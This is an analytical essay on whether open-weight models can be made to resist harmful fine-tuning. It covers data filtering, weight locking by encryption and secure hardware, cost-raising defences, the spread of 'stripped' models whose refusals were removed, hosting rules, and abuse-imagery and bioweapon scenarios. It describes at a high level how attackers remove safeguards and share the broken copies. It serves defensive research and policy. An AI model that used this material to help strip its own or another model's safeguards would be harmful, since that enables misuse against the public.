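| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Step at 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
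| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, adjusted | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, adjusted | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The adjustment erased the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model also took longer than the filtered model to reach 60 per cent. Slow learning in this attack is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

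Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model is represented, and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". Their results don't fully support this. On the held-out questions, which better test what a model has learned, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. With three seeds and 100 questions, the remaining 6-point gap could be real or due to chance.

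The comparison was also uneven because only the filtered model received an adjustment meant to speed it up, and an attacker could try the same adjustment on the unfiltered model. The cost multiple defined earlier should compare the fastest attack on each model, so it can't be calculated from this experiment.

The experiment also did not repeat the longer attack on scientific documents. It used multiple-choice questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded because a model can guess the answers. The filtered model's final score on held-out questions was 45.3 per cent, about the same as the score from always choosing the longest answer on the full test. It is still unknown whether the adjustment would shorten a 305-million-token attack.

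The same type of adjustment had a larger effect on the unlearned BERT-Tiny model, cutting recovery from 280 steps to 25. That comparison used a single seed, but it suggests that a defence's measured delay can depend heavily on something an attacker can change with almost no effort.

Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They accept that filtering and unlearning may slow an attack, and they limit their formal claim to certificates based on information alone. A guarantee would also need to control how the model changes during training. Filtering therefore remains a plausible way to increase the amount of data an attacker needs, but there is no proof that it provides strong resistance or even a minimum delay.

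### Locking the weights

A defender could instead try to prevent unauthorised people from using or changing the weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* proposes cryptographic methods as a possible way to achieve strong resistance and cites Deep-Lock, a 2020 scheme for authorising the use of neural networks. In July 2026, Karatzikos and colleagues posted a preprint on weight locking for open-weight genomic models, which are trained on DNA sequences.

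The simplest lock is encryption, which turns the file into apparently random data that only someone with the right key can decrypt. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Under the definitions used here, this is weak resistance, because the search would eventually end. But no attacker could finish the search in practice, so the distinction doesn't matter as long as the encryption has no hidden flaw.

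This protection lasts only while the file stays encrypted. To run the model, a computer has to multiply the weights by other numbers, which normally means decrypting them first. The strength of the lock therefore depends on where the key is:

| Location of the key | Who can run the model | What prevents harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer, on behalf of users | The developer's control of the servers |
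| The user's computer | The user | Nothing, once the weights are decrypted |
| A secure chip | Anyone who has an approved chip | The chip's resistance to tampering |

If only the developer has the key, nobody can use the encrypted weights without the developer's help. If users have it too, encryption only keeps out everyone else, because users can decrypt the weights, save an ordinary copy, and train it like any other open model.

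Digital signatures have a similar weakness. They let software check whether anyone has altered a model file and refuse to run it if so. But attackers control their own machines and can use software that skips the check. Signatures help people confirm that they have the genuine model, but can't stop anyone from using an altered one.

Secure hardware comes closest to making the first premise false. The chip holds the key, decrypts the weights internally and returns only the model's answers. The user can run the model privately and as often as they like, but can't read or modify it. The guarantee depends on the chip's design and manufacturer, not on the shape of the loss or the length of an attack.

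A hardware lock has to work on every chip that runs the model, because a skilled group that extracts the weights from a single chip can publish them. An amateur with $1,000 could not afford an extraction that costs $1 million, but could download the result. Changing the key would protect only future releases, since the developer could not lock the copied weights again.

Homomorphic encryption lets people calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The answers are also encrypted, so someone with the key has to decrypt each one. If the developer holds the key, users again depend on a service. Cryptographers have also studied program obfuscation, which aims to let people run a program without learning how it works. General methods with strong guarantees are far too slow for a large language model.

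Even perfect resistance to harmful fine-tuning would protect only the weights. An attacker could still try to trick the model through prompts, give it dangerous documents to interpret, or use its answers to train another model. Training on its answers would cost more than fine-tuning the original, but might cost much less than starting from scratch. Developers of a model that already has dangerous knowledge would therefore still have to rely on its refusals, whereas a model trained on data filtered to remove that knowledge would have less to reveal.

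### How open a locked model would be

A locked model keeps some of the benefits of open weights. If the chip doesn't need to contact the developer, users can run the model without an internet connection and keep their data private. The developer also can't withdraw the model or change its behaviour without warning.

But researchers could not examine the weights to learn how the model works or look for hidden faults. Users could not compress the model to fit a cheaper computer, and people without approved chips could not run it. Whoever controls the chips would have a say in who uses the model, which conflicts with the decentralised access that O'Brien and colleagues list among the advantages of openness.

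The lock would also fail the trainability condition unless it allowed some fine-tuning. The developer could let the chip accept approved training jobs, but someone would have to decide which datasets are harmless. This would amount to a fine-tuning service running on the customer's hardware, with the same difficulty recognising harmful examples mixed into ordinary data.

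## Whether weak resistance makes people safer

Locked weights suit few open models, so a defence usually has to aim for weak resistance. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) expect practical defences to achieve weak resistance at most. Whether making misuse more expensive reduces harm depends on who wants to misuse the model, how much they can spend and what they could use instead.

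### The case for raising the cost

The argument has three premises:

1. Many people who would misuse an open model have small budgets.
2. A defence can raise the cost of harmful fine-tuning above those budgets.
3. People who can't afford to misuse the model do less harm.

If all of these hold, the defence reduces harm even though some attackers still succeed. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model for fraud if they could remove its refusals. To do so, 800 of them would spend up to $100 and the other 200 would spend up to $10,000. A defence that raises the cost of removing the refusals from $20 to $500 stops the 800. If each person would have done the same amount of harm, total harm falls by 80 per cent.

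A defence that multiplies the cost of an attack stops only the people who could afford the old cost but not the new one, so its effect depends on the original cost as well as the multiple. TAR's measured multiple of 6.6 would raise the cost of a 36-cent attack to $2.38, which would deter almost nobody. If the attack had originally cost $300, the same multiple would have raised that to $1,980, about twice the budget of RAND's amateur.

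### Who the extra cost would stop

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models. This supports the argument that weak resistance makes people safer less than it seems to, because most of these users would never fine-tune a model anyway. Ordinary refusals already hinder them, so a defence against fine-tuning adds nothing. Such a defence matters only for people who would fine-tune an unprotected model themselves but give up on a protected one.

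There is no good count of this group, but there is some evidence that small changes in effort affect how many people remove safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers "stripped" models on Hugging Face, meaning models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Before November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, people published about 338 stripped models a month, up from about 89, and the number of people who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. If the reduced effort drew more people in, making removal harder should deter some of them.

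The tool accounts for only part of the increase. It produced a little over half of the new models. Other or unidentified methods produced about 150 a month, which is still well above 89.

More stripped models also didn't clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs searched for public software projects built on them and found that new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up months before the tool appeared, at about the time another service made stripped models easy to install. Inconvenience seems to have limited use more than short supply did. So a defence that makes stripped models harder to produce could barely reduce their use once a few convenient copies exist.

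It is also uncertain whether a defence can raise the cost above even a small budget. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they think it unclear whether anyone can yet build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. A defence might still stop people who run out of patience or skill before they run out of money. Even the $14 search described earlier requires somebody to set up the runs, test the results and work out what went wrong. But software can do much of that work, and once one person has written it, others need much less patience or skill.

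People can also get harmful help from a model without fine-tuning it, and a defence against fine-tuning doesn't necessarily affect those methods.

Even a perfect defence could preserve only the refusals a model had at release. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a 2026 pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused 57 per cent of requests. Two of the 27 were versions stripped of their refusals, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The refusals were therefore worth protecting, but an attacker who failed to remove them would still have had a model that often answered.

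### One person can break the model for everyone

The argument so far has not accounted for attackers sharing their results. Someone who breaks a defence can publish the modified model, and anyone can then download it without repeating the attack. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) emphasise this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company that makes the open-weight GLM models. They sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to the developer's, and warn against judging any group separately, since ordinary users can run a model once a skilled team has removed its defences.

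Suppose 5,000 people attack a protected model and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

On average, five of them succeed. But a successful attack harms other people's protection only if the attacker shares the result. If 1 per cent of successful attackers publish, each of the 5,000 has a 0.001 per cent chance of producing a public copy, and the chance that at least one appears is

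1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 4.9 per cent

The result depends heavily on how many people try and how many of the successful ones publish:

| Attackers | At least one succeeds | Public copy if 1% publish | Public copy if 20% publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5% | 63% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | over 99.9% |

New people trying each year have the same effect as a larger initial group. If 5,000 new people tried every year for ten years and 1 per cent of those who succeeded published, the chance of a public copy would reach 39 per cent.

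A publication rate of 1 per cent may be reasonable for criminals, who gain little from sharing and might attract attention, but it is probably far too low for hobbyists, who often remove refusals to share the result. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists also try, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance of success as the 5,000 criminals, and 90 per cent of the hobbyists who succeed publish. The chance that at least one hobbyist releases a public copy is then 59 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the criminals. Hobbyists who mean no harm may therefore be more likely than criminals to undo a defence for everyone.

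The 10a Labs survey covers only published models, so it can't supply the true publication rate, but it does show how far those models spread. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. A commercial AI service paid a developer to make another stripped model, and volunteers then published 73 repackaged versions. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked a sample by hand. They may also include the same weights more than once, because they count repositories.

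Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimate too high or too low. If every attacker uses the same method, they may all fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds could be far below 99.3 per cent. But attackers also learn from each other, and one person's account of a partial success can raise everyone else's chance of success above 0.1 per cent.

Weak resistance can still make a public copy much less likely, but only if it brings the expected number of published copies well below one. With 5,000 attackers and a 20 per cent publication rate, one copy would appear on average, and a defence that made success ten times less likely would cut the chance of any copy appearing from 63 to 10 per cent. With 250,000 attackers, the same defence would reduce the average from 50 copies to five, so at least one would still be almost certain to appear.

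### What hosting rules change

A public copy matters less if few people can find it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get it from other sites or from someone who kept the files.

Hosts have done little so far to restrict stripped models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of stripped models, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of these as unsuitable for some audiences, and flagged models remain available. The stripped models averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8 per cent had more than 10,000. A few popular models therefore account for most of the downloads, and removing them could affect many users. Download counts don't show how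 many people used a model or what they did with it.

Copying is also concentrated in a few accounts. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of these accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 models, but copies derived from them remained elsewhere. Removing the original model has even less effect, because the copies are in other people's accounts and on other sites.

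Hosting rules would probably work better for a model with some resistance than for one with none. If hundreds of people can strip a model in an afternoon, a host that deletes one version will soon face another. Enforcement would be easier if only two people had ever managed it, because the host would have two sources to trace and users who lost access couldn't easily make a replacement. Rules could also discourage publication, though they would not affect anyone who breaks the model privately. In the example with 5,000 attackers, lowering the publication rate from 20 to 10 per cent would reduce the chance of a public copy from 63 to 39 per cent.

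### Whether another model would do

A defence can achieve less when attackers can use other models or tools instead. Policy discussions frame this in terms of marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A defence can't prevent more harm than the unprotected release would have added.

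Estimates from 2026 of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones are close to the six months to a year given earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". The gap also depends on the skill. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5.

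These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they give roughly the longest time a protected model could go without an open rival. A model would have about that long if it matched the best closed systems when it was published. Most open models have open competitors that are nearly as good. If a protected model is two months ahead of the next unprotected one, its defence can keep that level of ability from attackers for only about two months, even if nobody ever breaks it.

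Developers can use this reasoning to excuse almost any release, because each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But the increases compound, so ten successive releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total. Weak resistance could slow this growth if most developers adopted it, but a developer who adopts it alone takes on the drawbacks and gets little of the benefit.

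Developers of widely used open models do not yet appear to train them to resist harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models and six image or video models, and none mentioned such training. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of what harmful fine-tuning could do. Developers may have used methods they didn't report, but in late 2025 attackers could choose from many models with no stated protection.

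Ordinary web searches are another possible substitute. Tech Against Terrorism ran searches equivalent to its prompts and compared the results with the models' answers. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. This is some evidence that models add to the risk from search engines, although a single such answer was enough to count a model, and an answer can go beyond search results without being enough to act on.

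### The attackers with the most money

A defence that stops only people with small budgets will not stop state programmes and organised groups, who could do the most damage. As described earlier, Rosati and colleagues accept this limitation for the security regime. The objection is strongest for very large models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. These attackers are also the ones best able to afford the extra cost that a defence adds.

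In 10a Labs' data, 41 per cent of repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small enough to run on a good laptop. Extra cost is most likely to deter the people who use these models, but the models are also less capable than larger ones and easier to replace.

A large model's size doesn't always exclude amateurs, because someone else can run it for them. The Combating Terrorism Center calls size a "logistics barrier" that disappears once someone offers a model stripped of its safeguards as an online service. Customers then need only an account, though whoever sets up the service still needs a large budget.

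The main reply to the objection is that AI could change who is dangerous. A capable group with $1 million may already have experts and need little help from a model. But a model that helped novices build weapons would make people with small budgets dangerous for the first time. There are far more of these people, so stopping them from misusing the model could prevent serious harm even if it didn't stop states. This reply holds only if novices can't download a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards.

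Individuals and small groups already use AI in violence. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These are linked to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The count isn't limited to open models, so it doesn't show how many of these people needed a model with its safeguards removed, or how many would have stopped without one.

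### Benefits that don't depend on stopping attackers

The case for weak resistance is strongest for accidents, such as when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. A company that does this won't search for settings that break the defence, so a fairly small increase in recovery time could outlast its whole training run. The sharing problem also mostly disappears, because one company's accident doesn't help anyone else have the same one, although the company could still publish the weakened model.

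The defence has to allow harmless fine-tuning, because otherwise it prevents accidents only by stopping people from adapting the model. It should also be tested on harmless data, since tests on purely harmful data don't show how it behaves when an ordinary business fine-tunes the model. If many applications are built on one base model, the defence could prevent the same fault from appearing in all of them.

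Rosati and colleagues also suggest, in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, that legal liability may push developers to restrict harmful fine-tuning with something stronger than a licence, which attackers can easily ignore. A developer might cite immunisation as evidence of reasonable care. It is uncertain how much that would help, because it is still unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Lower liability protects the developer but not necessarily the public. The public gains if the prospect of liability makes developers test their defences properly, but not if courts accept as reasonable care a defence that fails after a few cents' worth of training.

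Delaying an inevitable break can be useful, but only if people use the time to prepare. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release. If a defence turned five days into 50, software companies would have about six more weeks to find and repair weaknesses that the model could exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other preparations, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, but finds little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm.

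A developer can also gain time by delaying the release of the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Unlike immunisation, delaying gives the developer full control until the weights are released, including the option to change the plan if the tests go badly.

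Supporters often describe weak resistance as one layer among several, but an extra layer helps only if it stops attackers the others miss. If three safeguards each stop half of all attackers and work independently, only one attacker in eight gets past all of them. Safeguards often fail for the same reasons, though, and if the same skilled half can defeat all three, half of the attackers still get through. A better combination would require different resources at each stage. For example, data filtering could force an attacker to find expert documents, immunisation could lengthen the training, and DNA screening could make materials harder to buy.

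### How a defence could increase risk

A developer who trusts a defence might release a model that it would otherwise have kept closed. If the defence reduces misuse by 20 per cent, releasing a model that is 25 per cent more dangerous cancels the benefit, and anything more dangerous leaves the public worse off. Zloczower and colleagues conclude from their experiments that nobody should treat current defences as durable protection. Casper and colleagues warn more generally about "safety washing", in which developers present something as progress on safety when it isn't.

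There is no clear example of a developer releasing a riskier model because of a claim that it weakly resists harmful fine-tuning. This is poor reassurance, since hardly any developers report using defences against such fine-tuning.

The usual remedy is to judge a release by what an attacker could make of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues propose a framework in which a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips the safeguards or maliciously fine-tunes the model. Otherwise, the developer should limit or stage access, or suspend the release. They also want estimates of the remaining risk to include extra uncertainty, because safeguards are hard to test and often prove weaker than they first seem.

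This rule guards against false assurance, but it gives developers little reason to build weak resistance. If the decision to release already assumes that someone will strip the model's safeguards, a defence that triples the cost of removing them won't change the decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have limited incentives to develop such safeguards. They still favour the research because they think each imperfect method can reduce some harm and several together could reduce more.

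The defence may also harm legitimate users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists benefits of adapting open models, such as support for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. A defence that makes this adaptation harder harms every such user, while its benefit depends on how many attackers it stops. TAR lowered general knowledge scores by more than ten points on average, a large loss for users who would never have misused the model.

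*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that frustrated users can also weaken the defence. In the calculation above, they would be extra attackers with a good reason to break the model and no reason to hide the result. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the 1,643 software projects it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Many were general chatbots, document tools or security tools. A defence that gets in the way of such projects could give attackers the help of skilled volunteers, so trainability matters for resistance as well as for users.

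### Abusive imagery

Many separate offenders produce sexual abuse imagery. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Each offender who gives up reduces the harm, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only some of them. Many probably have small budgets and little technical skill, as the argument for weak resistance assumes.

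Sharing and substitution can greatly reduce the protection that weak resistance gives. As an invented example, suppose a new image model will be useful for two years, and its defence deters 60 per cent of the people who would have misused it. If a stripped copy becomes widely available after six months, the defence works for only a quarter of that time, and the reduction in misuse over the two years falls to 15 per cent. If four-fifths of the deterred offenders use an older model instead, the reduction falls to 3 per cent.

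Older models are already available and nobody can recall them, so weak resistance is most likely to matter for a model that offers offenders something new, such as much more realistic video. It has to make harmful fine-tuning take more effort than casual offenders will put up with, and hosts have to remove copies with the protection stripped out quickly enough that most offenders would need to do the fine-tuning themselves. Other developers of similar models would also have to protect theirs. Under those conditions, even a fivefold or tenfold increase in effort could help, provided that the original attack took enough effort for the increase to be noticeable.

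### A biological weapon

For a biological weapon, the number of people a defence deters may hardly matter. A defence that stops 999 out of 1,000 interested people has failed if the remaining one leads a group that can build the weapon. The group doesn't need a public copy of the model with the defence removed, because it can remove the defence privately.

The defence has to make the attack cost more than that group can spend. Against a group with $1 million, TAR's 6.6-fold increase in cost would be enough only if the attack on an undefended model already cost more than about $150,000. For a 36-cent attack, the defence would have to multiply the cost by nearly 3 million, and the group could train the small model in that example from scratch for about $1 million.

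The need for expert data may be a better obstacle than the need for computing power, as earlier sections explained. But researchers have mostly measured resistance in training steps, so there is little evidence on how many more examples a group like this would need to overcome a given defence.

For weak resistance to make people safer, the model also has to be hard to replace. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of the same name, reports that 23 per cent of the best-performing specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools do different jobs from a general language model, so they may not replace the help a group wants from one, but they could supply parts of it.

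Against a group like this, multiplying the resources needed for harmful fine-tuning matters only if the group can't easily buy those resources, no equally useful model is available, and nobody else has published a copy with the safeguards removed. A shorter delay could still help if it lasted until DNA suppliers had introduced effective screening, which the group couldn't get around by training the model further.
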